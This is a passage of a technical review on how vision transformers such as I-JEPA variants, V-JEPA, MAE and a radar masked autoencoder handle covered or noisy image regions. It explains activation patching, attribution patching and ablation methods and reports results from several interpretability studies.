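PhiJEPA is a variant of I-JEPA with two prediction stages. The encoder receives a quarter of the patches from a picture with altered colours, blur or noise. A single transformer block then predicts the hidden tokens of a differently altered copy, and an MLP, which cannot move information between positions, converts each predicted token into the corresponding token of the clean picture. On the same segmentation test, PhiJEPA's predicted tokens reached 49.1 per cent before the MLP and 48.9 after it. Training with the MLP improved the features, but applying it at test time did not raise this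 score.

Yamada and Tsai then covered an actual object, the T-shaped block in PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes the block across a table. In 300 frames, they placed a magenta square of 4 by 4 patches over the block. They filled in the covered tokens in several ways and compared each result with the tokens from the uncovered frame. None of the networks had been trained on PushT.

| How the covered tokens were filled (PhiJEPA) | Cosine similarity to the uncovered frame | Block and agent state recovered |
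|---|---|---|
| Not filled, encoder processes the magenta square | 0.767 | 16% |
| Pixels painted by MAE, then encoded | 0.713 | 29% |
| Pixels painted by a classical algorithm, then encoded | 0.775 | 33% |
| Nearest visible token copied | 0.825 | 39% |
| PhiJEPA's own predictor | 0.897 | 53% |

For the last column, they searched 3,300 uncovered frames for the one with the most similar features. They counted a success if the positions of the block and agent and the block's angle in that frame nearly matched the truth. This is a more demanding measure than cosine similarity, which is already 0.767 when the encoder simply processes the magenta square. For example, the predictor in Simple I-JEPA, the same design without the altered pictures and the second stage, reached a similarity of 0.888, but the model's best state recovery with any filling method was 16 per cent.

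State recovery has its own weaknesses as a measure. DINOv2 scored 42 per cent without any filling, and nearby frames from the same recording can make a match easier. The large gap in state recovery also did not appear when Yamada and Tsai used the features to plan the agent's movements. Simple I-JEPA with its predictor succeeded in 63 per cent of trials and PhiJEPA in 59 per cent, up from 33 per cent for both without filling.

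This experiment is the closest so far to the example of the dog behind the fence, with two reservations. First, the experimenters supplied the location of the magenta square, and the predictor worked only from the uncovered patches. The covered patches were therefore in effect masked, and the model did not have to detect that something was in front of the block. Second, the square was centred on the block, so its location alone indicated roughly where the block was.

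PhiJEPA's encoder performs much worse when the covered part of an image isn't marked as missing. A small attention-based classifier on its features scored 67.9 per cent on ImageNet with a random 75 per cent of patches deleted, but only 47.1 per cent with a plain square painted over half of each picture.

### Retraining the predictor to look behind things

*OccJEPA* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) outlines whole objects in video, including the parts behind other objects. The system receives the outline of an object's visible part and deletes every token less than a quarter covered by this outline, which removes both the occluder and the background. The predictor of V-JEPA 2.1 then fills the gaps, and a small decoder turns the result into an outline of the whole object. The decoder also receives the encoder's features of the complete clip, including the occluder.

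V-JEPA's original training doesn't reward inferring what an occluder hides, so Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor further on clips where the objects' complete outlines were known, and adjusted the encoder slightly. On SAIL-VOS, a set of video-game scenes, the overlap between the predicted and true hidden regions was 43.7 per cent. It was 37.3 per cent when the predictor started from random weights and 35.2 per cent without a predictor. Three quarters of the predictor's contribution therefore came from its pretraining. A pixel decoder from VideoMAE, a video version of MAE, helped its own encoder by a similar amount, so the benefit isn't specific to predicting features.

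They also looked for the part of the network that completes the object. They counted a token at a hidden part of the object as object-like if its vector was closer to the object's visible tokens than to the background.

| Features at hidden parts of the object | Object-like tokens |
|---|---|
| Predictor as released | 11.4% |
| Predictor after further training | 66.5% |
| Encoder in that same model | 45.8% |
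| Predictor trained from random weights | 6.6% |
| Encoder in that same model | 61.8% |

Only 3.6 per cent of background tokens in the further-trained predictor's output were object-like, so it wasn't spreading the object everywhere. When the predictor started from random weights, the encoder did most of the completion instead, and the final outlines were worse. The two models had the same architecture, data and number of training steps, so the predictor's starting weights (and a learning rate chosen to suit them) determined which part mostly filled in the hidden region.

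The encoder's percentages call for some caution, because an occluder that resembles the object, such as one person in front of another, could also count as object-like. The low figure for the released predictor suggests that V-JEPA 2.1 seldom continues an object behind an occluder without further training to do so. Unlike a photograph, a 24-frame clip may show in one frame a leg that is hidden in another, so the predictor can sometimes carry the leg over without inferring its shape.

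## Activation patching: the method and what it shows in MLP blocks

Swapping a whole decoder or predictor shows what that part can do, but not which of the 24 blocks inside a ViT-Base encoder matters for a covered object. Activation patching can test single blocks and even single neurons. An experimenter copies an internal value from one run of a trained network into another run and measures how far the output moves. ("Patching" here means mending and has nothing to do with image patches.)

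### Copying an activation and scoring the result

The method needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a picture with and without noise:

1. Run the network on the clean picture, score the output and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted picture and score the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted picture again, but overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the stored clean one. The later layers then compute as usual.
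4. Score this output and compare it with the other two.
5. Repeat for other places.

The result is usually given as

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is 0.80 for the clean run, 0.50 for the corrupted run and 0.62 for the patched run. The corruption lowered the score by 0.30 and the copied activation restored 0.12 of that, so recovery is 0.12 / 0.30, or 40 per cent.

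Recovery is negative if the copy makes the output worse, but some software hides this. The WorldModelLens library, described in *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), limits recovery to values between 0 and 1, so a harmful copy looks the same as one that has no effect. Recovery also becomes unstable when the corruption does little damage. If the clean score is 0.80 and the corrupted score is 0.78, a chance fluctuation of 0.01 counts as 50 per cent recovery. Wang and Lu therefore kept only pairs of pictures in which removing the misleading cue changed the class score by more than a set threshold.

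A high recovery can also be trivial. If the experimenter copies every token of the residual stream after layer 5, layers 6 to 12 receive the same input as in the clean run, so they produce the clean output and recovery is 100 per cent. Copying after layer 1 or layer 11 would give the same result. CrossMAE is an exception, because its decoder also receives features from other encoder layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a trivial case to check its code. Copying the last-layer vector from which a small sequence model computes its answer gave a recovery of exactly 1.000.

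Copying the output of a single block is more informative. With an MLP block, a token after the copy equals

x'' = x' (corrupted) + MLP output (clean)

and whatever the earlier blocks wrote is still corrupted. Often no single component recovers much. In models that answer questions about pictures, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports a recovery of 0.98 to 1.0 for the vision encoder's complete output, but low values for each of the encoder's attention heads. The information was all there, spread over many heads.

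Activation patching can only reveal what differs between the two runs. A clean and a noisy copy of a picture have the same patch positions, so a scan will miss components that deal only with position, even though these can be vital. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with learned position embeddings. In a supervised ViT-Base, the resulting spatial structure reached 93 per cent of its peak within two layers. Moving the internal position features between patches, with the picture unchanged, reduced the ImageNet accuracy of networks with learned embeddings by 24 to 31 points.

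### Restoring a clean value or removing it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the output. The reverse copy, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the clean activation is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with a small example why the two tests can disagree. If a later component responds only when A and B are both clean, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run removes the response. If either A or B is enough, restoring A brings the response back, but corrupting A in the clean run has no effect because B still works.

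An encoder might be able to recognise the dog behind the fence from either its head or its tail. Corrupting only the head's tokens would then leave recognition intact, wrongly suggesting that the head plays no part.

Patching one site at a time misses joint effects between sites. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates the size of this gap for idealised networks whose output is a polynomial of up to third degree in the activations at several sites. If the connections are affine (linear plus a constant), single-site patching cannot detect 30.0 per cent of the dimensions of this class of polynomials with two sites and 71.4 per cent with five. These figures match the share of terms that mix sites, which is three of ten for two sites u and v (uv, u²v and uv²) and 40 of 56 for five. Recognising two fragments as one animal may well depend on such terms, because neither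 fragment alone is evidence that they belong together.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation from a clean run depends on clean versions of everything before it. If copying the output of the third MLP block repairs the picture, the attention blocks in layers 1 to 3 may be partly responsible, because they supplied that block's clean input. Path patching, which lets a copied activation affect only one chosen later component, can help separate their effects.

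### Estimating the effect from a gradient

The MLP blocks of a ViT-Base encoder contain 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, and testing each by activation patching takes one extra run per neuron and picture. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = gradient of the score × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for all neurons.

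The estimate is exact only if the score follows a straight line between the two activations. For example, if the score is a², with a = 1 in the corrupted run and a = 3 in the clean run, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2 and a changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add half the curvature times the squared change in activation. Here that adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 8. In the language models they tested, most of the error came from how later layers responded, not from the neuron's own curvature, and corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse.

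*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. Attention weights may be saturated, so that a small change has no effect but a large one would. Positive and negative effects may also cancel out. How much this matters varies from model to model. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in one robot-control model (r = 0.089).

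Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) corrected for this noise when selecting the internal features that explain a classification, and the selected features then reproduced the network's behaviour up to 1.6 times as faithfully. Attribution patching is therefore best used to shortlist candidates, which the experimenter then tests with actual activation patching on new images.

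### Holding a later signal still

If restoring an activation helps, the improvement has to reach the output through later components. A hold tests one of these routes. The experimenter restores the early activation but fixes a later signal at its value from the corrupted run, while everything else responds normally. The share of the gain that disappears is

(patched − patched with hold) / (patched − corrupted)

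In the earlier example, restoring an activation raised the score from 0.50 to 0.62. If a hold on an attention head lowers the score to 0.59, it has removed 0.03 of the 0.12 gain, or 25 per cent. A hold only keeps the signal at its corrupted value, which still contributes to the output, so the result does not show what would happen if the component were missing.

### An experiment for a covered object

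In the example of the dog behind the fence, the clean picture shows the dog unobstructed, and the corrupted picture is the same photograph with a fence painted over it. The score could measure how well a fixed linear probe outlines the whole dog. The experimenter selects which activations to copy according to layer, position (covered tokens, visible parts of the dog, or lawn) and block (attention or MLP output).

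Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the tokens that the fence touches. Copying those tokens removes the fence, so recovery is 100 per cent, while copying the visible tokens does nothing. Attention then spreads the difference to the visible tokens, so recovery from the covered tokens should fall with depth and recovery from the visible ones should rise. The two curves may cross at different layers for different pictures, so averaging them could blur the crossing point. Wang and Lu found variation of this kind when they trained a small module to rebuild a cue's tokens from the surrounding ones. On bird photographs, an index of the cue's remaining influence was 0.14 when the module could act at a different layer for each picture, and 0.27 at the best fixed layer.

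But the clean activations come from a run in which the dog was in full view, so the experimenter supplies the information about the missing fur. This is a serious weakness in the design because high recovery would show where that information is useful, but not that the network can infer it.

A better pair of pictures would show the same fence, with a brown dog behind it in one and a white dog in the other. The tokens for patches that the fence covers completely start out identical in both runs, so copying them before the first layer changes nothing. If copying them from the white-dog run into the brown-dog run after layer 8 shifts the output from brown towards white, attention must have carried evidence of the colour to those positions, and the rest of the network must be using it. As with probes, lawn tokens equally far from the visible fur would serve as a control.

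Nobody appears to have published either version of activation patching for an MAE or I-JEPA encoder. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) used it in MAE's decoder, copying activations in both directions to rank attention heads for contour completion. WorldModelLens supports activation patching in I-JEPA, but the demonstration by Challagundla and colleagues instead tests whether the visible image patches that receive the most attention in the predictor also matter most by a gradient-based measure. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and in three of the four layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Attention maps would therefore be a poor substitute for activation patching in the encoder.

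### Adding and removing an object

Huang and Chang (2025) used a closer design in their counting study, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer, originally trained with labels, to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background. The clean image contained objects A and B, and the corrupted image contained only A. They copied tokens between the two in both directions, one layer at a time.

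Copying B's tokens into the picture without B changed the count from 1 to 2, and copying the empty tokens into the picture with B changed it from 2 to 1. Both changes occurred only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token changed the count in the same way. A is identical in both pictures, so by then its token must have picked up information about the rest of the scene. In the last layers, only copying the class token changed the count.

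The researchers also fitted linear probes to the same tokens. In the middle layers, copying an object's token changed the answer, but a probe could barely read the count from that token. In the last layers, the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate, but copying the token did not change the answer. A probe on the tokens for the covered parts of a dog could likewise miss information the model uses or detect information it does not use.

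The middle-layer tokens contained imprecise information. In a picture with three objects, restoring the rectangle's tokens raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The network had also been trained to count, which requires every object to influence one shared answer, while MAE's training does not require this. In addition, the objects were removed from a blank background, not covered by other objects.

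### Speckle in a radar model

The most detailed patching study of a masked autoencoder concerns radar noise. Synthetic aperture radar forms images of the ground from reflected radio waves. Echoes from many small surfaces interfere with one another and produce a grain called speckle, which multiplies the true brightness:

I = R · S

Here R is how strongly the ground reflects at a given point, and S is a random factor with mean 1. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) study where this noise does damage inside SARMAE, a ViT-Base masked autoencoder (MAE). SARMAE started from the weights of an ImageNet MAE and continued training on radar images with simulated speckle.

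The test used generated scenes of edges, stripes and blocks, for which the true reflectivity is known. As in ordinary MAE training, the encoder received only a quarter of the patches. On one set of 72 scenes, the correlation between the predicted and true hidden pixels was 0.951 without speckle and 0.678 with it. The speckle affected only the visible patches. The hidden patches were removed by masking, and no object in the scenes covered another.

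An MLP block in this network computes 3,072 numbers for each token, passes each through the nonlinear function GELU and maps the results back to 768 numbers. Singh and Krishna call each of the 3,072 values a neuron. One MLP block at a time, they copied the clean values of all neurons into the noisy run at every visible token and the class token. Copying the first block's values had the largest effect, with a recovery of roughly 80 per cent. Copying that block's noisy values into the clean run also did the most damage.

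This scan ranks the encoder's MLP blocks against each other, not against its attention blocks. The first attention block comes before the first MLP block, so the clean values also include whatever that attention block gathered from other clean patches. The size of the change also differed between layers, so the ranking is only approximate.

### Sixty-four neurons out of 3,072

Singh and Krishna then looked for a small group of neurons in the first MLP block that could produce much of the block's recovery. They ranked the neurons by attribution on one set of scenes, tried groups of 8 to 256, and kept the smallest group that exceeded half the block's recovery. This group had 64 neurons, about 2 per cent of the block. On new scenes, restoring them recovered 44.1 per cent of the loss. The selection rule built in a value of around 40 per cent, so the more interesting results are that so few neurons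 were enough and that the effect held on new scenes.

On another set of new scenes, they compared this group with equally large groups from the same block.

| Basis for choosing 64 neurons | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the score (attribution) | 44.7% |
| Size of the change caused by speckle | 29.1% |
| Strength of activation | 13.4% |
| Random choice (three groups) | 0.2–5.1% |

To test whether any large change to these 64 neurons would help, Singh and Krishna copied in clean activations from a different scene of the same type. They scaled both interventions so that each changed every token by the same amount. Activations from the correct scene recovered 44.4 per cent, while those from the wrong scene gave −20.2 per cent. Inserting the neurons' average clean values was also harmful. The neurons therefore carry information about the particular scene, not just a general signal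 that the picture is clean. They also matter on images without speckle, where fixing them at their average clean values lowered the correlation by 0.042, while fixing six comparable groups lowered it by at most 0.002.

### The neurons that respond to the noise

The neurons that detect the damage are an obvious place to look for a repair. Singh and Krishna found 38 neurons across the 12 layers that responded more strongly to speckle than to the most similar other texture. These neurons reacted mostly to the skewed distribution of brightness values, and 37 still did so when the same values followed another texture's spatial arrangement. Of the 38, 36 kept their preference for speckle when most patches were hidden. Restoring those 36 to their clean values gave a recovery of −2.5 per cent.

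That comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets 36 neurons scattered over the network against 64 from the most effective block. But in the deeper layers, with equal numbers of neurons, those chosen by attribution recovered 18.8 per cent and those chosen by preference for speckle recovered −3.1 per cent. A preference for speckle is also different from a strong reaction to it. The 64 neurons that speckle changed most recovered 29.1 per cent, as the table shows.

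The repair might still have worked by changing the speckle-responsive neurons in later layers. When Singh and Krishna restored the 64 neurons but held the 36 speckle-responsive ones at their noisy values, 96.5 per cent of the gain remained. This is good evidence that the improvement takes other routes, although holding the 36 neurons was a mild intervention. In each layer, it prevented a change between 0.7 and 28.6 per cent of the size of the original repair.

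Similarly, finding a neuron that responds to fences would not show that the encoder uses it to discount the fence, or that changing the neuron would restore information about the dog.

### The route through the decoder

The 64 neurons belong to visible tokens, but the score concerns hidden patches, so the improvement can reach those patches only through attention in the decoder. A decoder head's output depends on its attention pattern (the weights) and its value vectors (what the tokens contribute).

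Singh and Krishna selected three heads in the first two decoder blocks and held each ingredient at its noisy version while restoring the 64 neurons:

| Held in the three heads | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|
| Complete output | 37.6% |
| Values | 37.2% |
| Attention patterns | 0.3% |

When the researchers matched the size of the change, six other groups of heads each removed less of the gain than the original group. So more than a third of the gain depends on better content passing through the original heads, while where they draw it from hardly needs to change. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, who found that MAE's first decoder layers choose their sources mainly by position, which was the same in the clean and noisy runs.

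Attention patterns would matter more if a fence covered part of the image. Speckle leaves each visible patch in place with roughly the same content, so a head can keep drawing on the same patches. If a slat covers one of those patches, the head draws in information about the slat unless its attention weights shift to other patches. The 0.3 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about occlusion by a fence.

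### The same test in an ImageNet MAE

Singh and Krishna repeated the scan on an MAE-Base model trained on ImageNet photographs, using the same kinds of simulated scenes. They report two ways of standardising the input because neither was clearly right for this model.

| | SARMAE | MAE, first setting | MAE, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MLP block to restore | first | third | third |
| Recovery from the whole block | 82.1% | 33.7% | 24.5% |
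| Recovery from selected neurons | 43.8% (64) | 18.0% (32) | 12.1% (16) |

When clean values were copied into the noisy run, the best site moved to the third block and the effects shrank. When noisy values were copied into the clean run, the first block still did the most damage. Corrupting the first block is therefore enough to spoil the reconstruction, even though repairing the third block restores it better. The two models differ in training data, training method and input processing, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of the shift. One possible cause is that SARMAE was trained with speckle and the ImageNet model was not, so SARMAE may have learned to remove this noise early.

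The 64 neurons are also specific to reconstruction. In another test, SARMAE's encoder received all 196 patches of each real radar image, and a linear classifier identified the type of land cover. Adding speckle lowered average precision from 47.8 to 28.2 per cent. Restoring the whole first MLP block recovered 21.9 per cent of this loss, while restoring the 64 neurons had no clear effect. Copying the block's noisy values into a clean run reproduced the entire loss. This pattern would be expected if good classification needs several clean signals at once, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example with A and B.

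### Noise that can be averaged away

Singh and Krishna also tried to repair the reconstruction without the clean picture. A linear model that predicted clean values for the 64 neurons from the noisy input recovered 20.6 per cent of the loss. Replacing each pixel of the noisy input with the average of the 7 by 7 pixels around it before running the network recovered 47.6 per cent.

The success of such a simple filter shows that much of the damage is local. Speckle distorts the evidence in a patch but leaves much of it there, so an MLP block can clean up the patch using only that patch's token. When a slat completely covers a patch of fur, no evidence of the fur remains there, and averaging over the wood can't recover it. The network has to infer the covered fur from other patches through attention, so the large effect of the first MLP block in SARMAE is no reason to expect the same block to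 restore a covered dog. The block might still help indirectly by processing the visible fur before attention passes the information on.

The wrong-scene comparison would also work for occlusion, with almost no changes. An experimenter could restore the covered tokens using activations from an image of another dog in the same pose, scaled to the same size. If those worked as well as activations from the dog behind the fence, the patch would be supplying only a general description of a dog.

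## Attention against MLP: experiments that remove or replace one component

Singh and Krishna's radar scan compared MLP blocks only with each other. Ablation offers a way to compare them with attention blocks, because an experimenter can drop either term from a layer's update. Without its attention block, for example, a layer reduces to

x'' = x + MLP(norm(x))

If removing a component's output makes the network's final output worse, some later computation relied on it. Nobody seems to have published this comparison between attention and MLP layers for occluded objects in a masked-image encoder. The closest experiments switch off attention heads in MAE's decoder or copy single blocks in networks trained with labels.

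### Switching off attention heads in MAE's decoder

*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* tests how MAE continues a broken line. Each picture shows fragments of a contour, and the mask hides one piece of it. The visible fragments line up with the missing piece in the aligned version but not in the disrupted version. The researchers trained the model, an MAE with a ViT-Base encoder, for another 500 epochs on 100,000 photographs. Its decoder has 8 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 128 heads in total.

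The researchers first ranked the heads on 24 pairs of pictures, one aligned and one disrupted, by copying each head's output from one picture to the other. A head ranked high if copying its output from the aligned picture improved the disrupted picture's reconstruction and copying in the other direction worsened the aligned picture's reconstruction. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero at every decoder position on 40 new aligned pictures.

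| Heads switched off | Squared error on the missing piece | Share of the gap to the disrupted version |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0560 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0604 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.0702 | 55% |
| 8 | 0.0744 | 72% |
| 16 | 0.0773 | 83% |
| 24 | 0.0790 | 90% |
| 32 | 0.0807 | 96% |
| none, disrupted version | 0.0817 | 100% |

Removing attention was certain to have some effect, because only attention can bring image content to MAE's mask tokens. Switching off all 128 heads would therefore remove everything the model infers about the masked region. The more informative result is that four heads, or 3 per cent, account for more than half of the effect.

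Without these heads, the model does about as badly as when the fragments don't line up, but this doesn't establish that the heads carry the evidence of alignment. If they carried only that evidence, the error should rise to the disrupted level and stay there. It was still rising slowly at 32 heads, the largest number tested. The researchers acknowledge that removing a quarter of a decoder's heads might damage any reconstruction, and they did not switch off 32 random heads on these 40 pictures for comparison.

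Another test did use random heads, on curved versions of the Kanizsa square, an illusion in which four notched discs suggest the outline of a square that isn't there. Removing the top-ranked heads generally hurt the outline more than removing equally many heads in 20 random orders. But the ranking came from the same 16 pictures as the test, which favours the ranked heads. The other experiment used new pictures but no random heads, so neither experiment compares ranked and random heads on new pictures.

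The researchers also found no general set of completion heads. When they switched off one head at a time, none of the 16 most important heads for contours were among the 16 most important for placing the Kanizsa outline correctly. Even within the Kanizsa task, the ranking of heads by their effect on the outline's position correlated only weakly with the ranking by their effect on its sharpness (a rank correlation of 0.28). The tasks use different masks and scores, so some of these differences may come from the measurements.

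The decoder heads also depend on what the encoder supplies. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on texforms, altered photographs that keep some texture and coarse form but scramble the objects. They then exchanged encoders and decoders between the two copies and tested them on a cross with one arm hidden. A model can close the gap with a straight edge, which continues the nearby lines, or restore the arm, which makes the cross symmetrical. The score is

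P = (error against straight edge − error against arm) / (sum of the two errors)

so +1 means that the model restored the arm and −1 that it drew the edge.

| Encoder trained further on | With the photograph decoder | With the texform decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | +0.83 | −0.59 |
| Texforms | −0.97 | −0.95 |

The photograph decoder, with all its heads intact, did not restore the arm from the texform encoder's output. The texform encoder may have lost the evidence for symmetry, or it may store that evidence in a form the photograph decoder can't use. The second explanation is quite possible because the two models were trained separately for 500 epochs.

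The further training also changed the model somewhat, so the head rankings may not hold exactly for the MAE that other studies use. On a circle with one lobe hidden, the original MAE came closer to the symmetrical completion, while the copy trained on photographs came slightly closer to the plain circle. In all these tests the model knew which patches were missing, and the researchers didn't switch off any MLP blocks, so the results don't compare attention with MLP blocks. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* mentions Arnold and Gröbner (2026), who linked heads in BEiT to a preference for convex completions. BEiT fills hidden positions inside its encoder, so those heads would be closer to the ones that matter for a covered dog.

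### One network, two answers

Mannes and colleagues ran the same test on attention and MLP blocks in a ViT-Base trained with labels. They ran 512 photographs through the network twice, once in the normal order and once with the contents of the patches shuffled while the position embeddings stayed in place. They then copied the output of one block at a time from the normal run into the shuffled run and measured classification accuracy and spatial structure, the rank correlation between how similar two patches' tokens are and how close together the patches lie in the grid.

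Copying the first MLP block's output restored 80 to 83 per cent of the spatial structure missing at the end of the network. Copying the last attention block's output restored 97 to 100 per cent of the lost accuracy but little of the structure. Which block appears most important therefore depends on whether recovery is measured by spatial structure or by accuracy.

The figure for the last attention block is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier uses only the class token and this block is that token's last chance to collect information from the patches. Copying the block's output therefore supplies a summary of the unshuffled image, which is almost as trivial as copying the final vector. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports a similar effect in ViT-Base. Omitting the first attention block reduced accuracy far more than omitting any later block except the last. The paper also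 attributes the last block's importance to the classifier.

Mannes and colleagues also replaced the first MLP block's output with its output for a different photograph, keeping every patch in its place. The spatial structure score barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73, but accuracy fell from 48.3 to 0.6 per cent. Using the block's average output over the whole dataset still gave a spatial structure score of 0.56, while shuffling the positions within the copied output lowered it to 0.26. For this score, the block mostly supplies a default pattern that depends on position and is the same for every photograph. However, its unmodified output also includes whatever the first attention block had gathered.

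The result changes again in networks with rotary position encoding, such as DINOv3. Every attention block in these networks rotates the vectors it compares by angles that depend on each patch's row and column. Position can enter only through attention, because no position embedding is added to the tokens. In one such network, copying the sixth attention block's output restored 45 per cent of the spatial structure missing at that point. Switching off the third, fourth or fifth attention block lowered the structure score by about 0.08 but changed accuracy on normal photographs by less than half a point.

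For the dog behind the fence, a score based on the label "dog" could single out different blocks than a score based on the tokens where the slats cover the dog.

### Backup components

Ablation underestimates a component's importance if other components can compensate for its removal. In the rotary networks, for example, Mannes and colleagues disabled the rotations in the first six blocks, which removed almost all information about position, and left them on in the last six. By the last block, the networks had rebuilt 50 to 71 per cent of the lost spatial structure.

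They then looked for the heads that rebuilt the information about occluded objects. In each of three classifiers, they disabled the rotations of six heads with the same index, one in each of the last six blocks.

| State of the first six blocks | Accuracy lost by disabling the main rebuilding head |
|---|---|
| Rotations disabled | 4.3 to 7.6 points |
| Rotations intact | 0.4 to 1.2 points |

An ordinary ablation in the intact network would have made this head look nearly dispensable. Networks with learned position embeddings had no such backup, because no later block adds position a second time. After Mannes and colleagues removed the position features early in these networks, a probe could not recover the lost information at any later layer.

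Evidence about a covered dog is probably more like the rotary case. The visible head and tail keep their tokens throughout the encoder, so if one attention head fails to bring their content to a covered position, a head in a later layer can still do so. Switching off single heads would then do little damage even if attention moved all the information. Removing heads in groups, as in the contour experiment, reduces this problem, but a group selected by testing each head separately can still leave out the backup heads.

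### Why zero can be a poor replacement

Setting an output to zero can also overstate a component's importance. Suppose a head adds between 4.9 and 5.1 to some coordinate, depending on the picture, with an average of 5. Only the variation around that average, at most 0.1, carries information about the picture. The later weights were trained with the average of 5 present, and setting the output to zero shifts the coordinate by about fifty times the largest variation. Replacing the output with its average removes the information but keeps the constant.

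Removing a head also changes coordinates the head didn't contribute to, because the network rescales each token before each block. A token with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If a head supplied the 4, removing that head leaves (3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). The first coordinate after rescaling is then 1 instead of 0.6, even though the head added nothing to it.

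The contour experiment replaced outputs with zeros, which removes both image-specific information and whatever the outputs have in common across images. Part of the rise in error may therefore come from losing the common part. This is a real possibility in MAE's first decoder layers, where heads attend mainly by position and may add nearly the same output for every image. Repeating the test with average outputs instead of zeros would help separate the two effects.

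Sometimes it hardly matters whether removed features are replaced with zeros or averages. When Mannes and colleagues removed the position features from the supervised ViT-Base, the structure score fell from 0.76 to 0.25 with zeros and 0.24 with averages. But averages can also mislead, since the average of black and white fur is a grey that no dog has. Singh and Krishna's radar reconstructions got worse when they inserted average clean values.

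A third option is to insert values from elsewhere, which tests the effect of wrong information. In the networks with learned embeddings, setting the position features to zero lowered accuracy by 16 to 22 points, and exchanging them between patches lowered it further. Exchanging them between photographs at the same position lowered it by at most 0.7 points, so replacement itself does little harm. False information about position therefore did more damage than missing information. A fence in front of an object also adds false information, while a mask only removes information, so an ablation that only deletes signals may underestimate the difficulty of occlusion.

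### Reading the parts of a layer separately

A probe on the residual stream can't separate the attention block's contribution from the MLP block's. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted linear classifiers at eight points within each layer, including the attention block's output, the MLP block's output and the MLP block's hidden values, which it computes before mapping them back to the size of a token. Across the 270 combinations of 15 vision networks and 18 datasets, the best probe used the MLP's hidden values in 64.8 per cent of cases and the residual stream after the layer in 5.9 per cent.

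These networks belong to four families: supervised vision transformers, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, which is trained to generate image patches and text in sequence. None is an MAE, BEiT or JEPA model. DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine a loss on masked patches with an image-level loss, but only the largest network in each DINO family was trained from scratch, and the smaller ones were trained to imitate it. The results therefore apply only partly to masked training.

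The hidden values also have an advantage unrelated to refinement. ViT-Base has four times as many hidden values as numbers in a token, and they come after a nonlinear function. Even a random nonlinear layer often makes classes easier to separate. Testing an untrained MLP of the same width would show how much of the advantage comes from learning.

Probing the last layer's hidden values instead of the final residual stream improved accuracy modestly. At the size of ViT-Large, the average gain was 2.3 points for the supervised network and 0.4 for DINOv3. Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes on clean pictures and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the damage increased, the best layer to probe moved earlier and the gain over the final residual stream grew. These tests can't show whether a covered position has gained any content, because none of the changes hides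 one object behind another and the probes read an average over all patches.

### Writing an answer and coping with a covered object

In *Readout ≠ Recovery*, Juanico (2026) did cover parts of objects in photographs, but studied another kind of model, Qwen3-VL, which is a language model that accepts pictures. The model has to find a named object and write the coordinates of a box around it. Juanico ranked the 2,560 numbers in the model's final hidden vector by how much they contribute to writing the coordinates when the picture is clean, then tested whether restoring the highest-ranked numbers would also help when a plain rectangle covers 40 per cent of the object's box.

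Restoring the 1,000 top-ranked numbers in the vector worked no better than restoring 1,000 random ones. When Juanico copied the clean values of the top 1,000 into the run with the covered object, the model found 50.3 per cent of the objects, compared with 52.1 per cent for the random numbers. In a smaller test, restoring the top 1,000 lowered the score by 4.3 points compared with no repair, while restoring random ones raised it by 1.5. Clean values can evidently do harm when the rest of the vector still comes from the run with the covered object, perhaps because the two parts no longer fit together. When Juanico restored half of the vector, choosing numbers by the same ranking did slightly better than choosing them at random.

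To trace the effect back to attention and MLP blocks, Juanico split the final vector into the half that contributes most to the coordinates and the remaining half. For each half, Juanico used an attribution estimate to rank the connections between components by their contribution to the difference between the clean and the covered run. A random half served as a control. Juanico then switched off the top connections on each list.

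| Connections switched off | Top half for coordinates | Remaining half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.4 points | −2.9 points | −3.2 points |
| 200 | −9.7 points | −19.2 points | −16.6 points |

Removing 200 connections from the list for writing coordinates did less damage than removing 200 from any other list. Finding a partly covered object therefore relies on many connections that contribute little to writing the answer. This is a reason not to assume that the heads in MAE with the largest effect on the output pixels also infer hidden objects.

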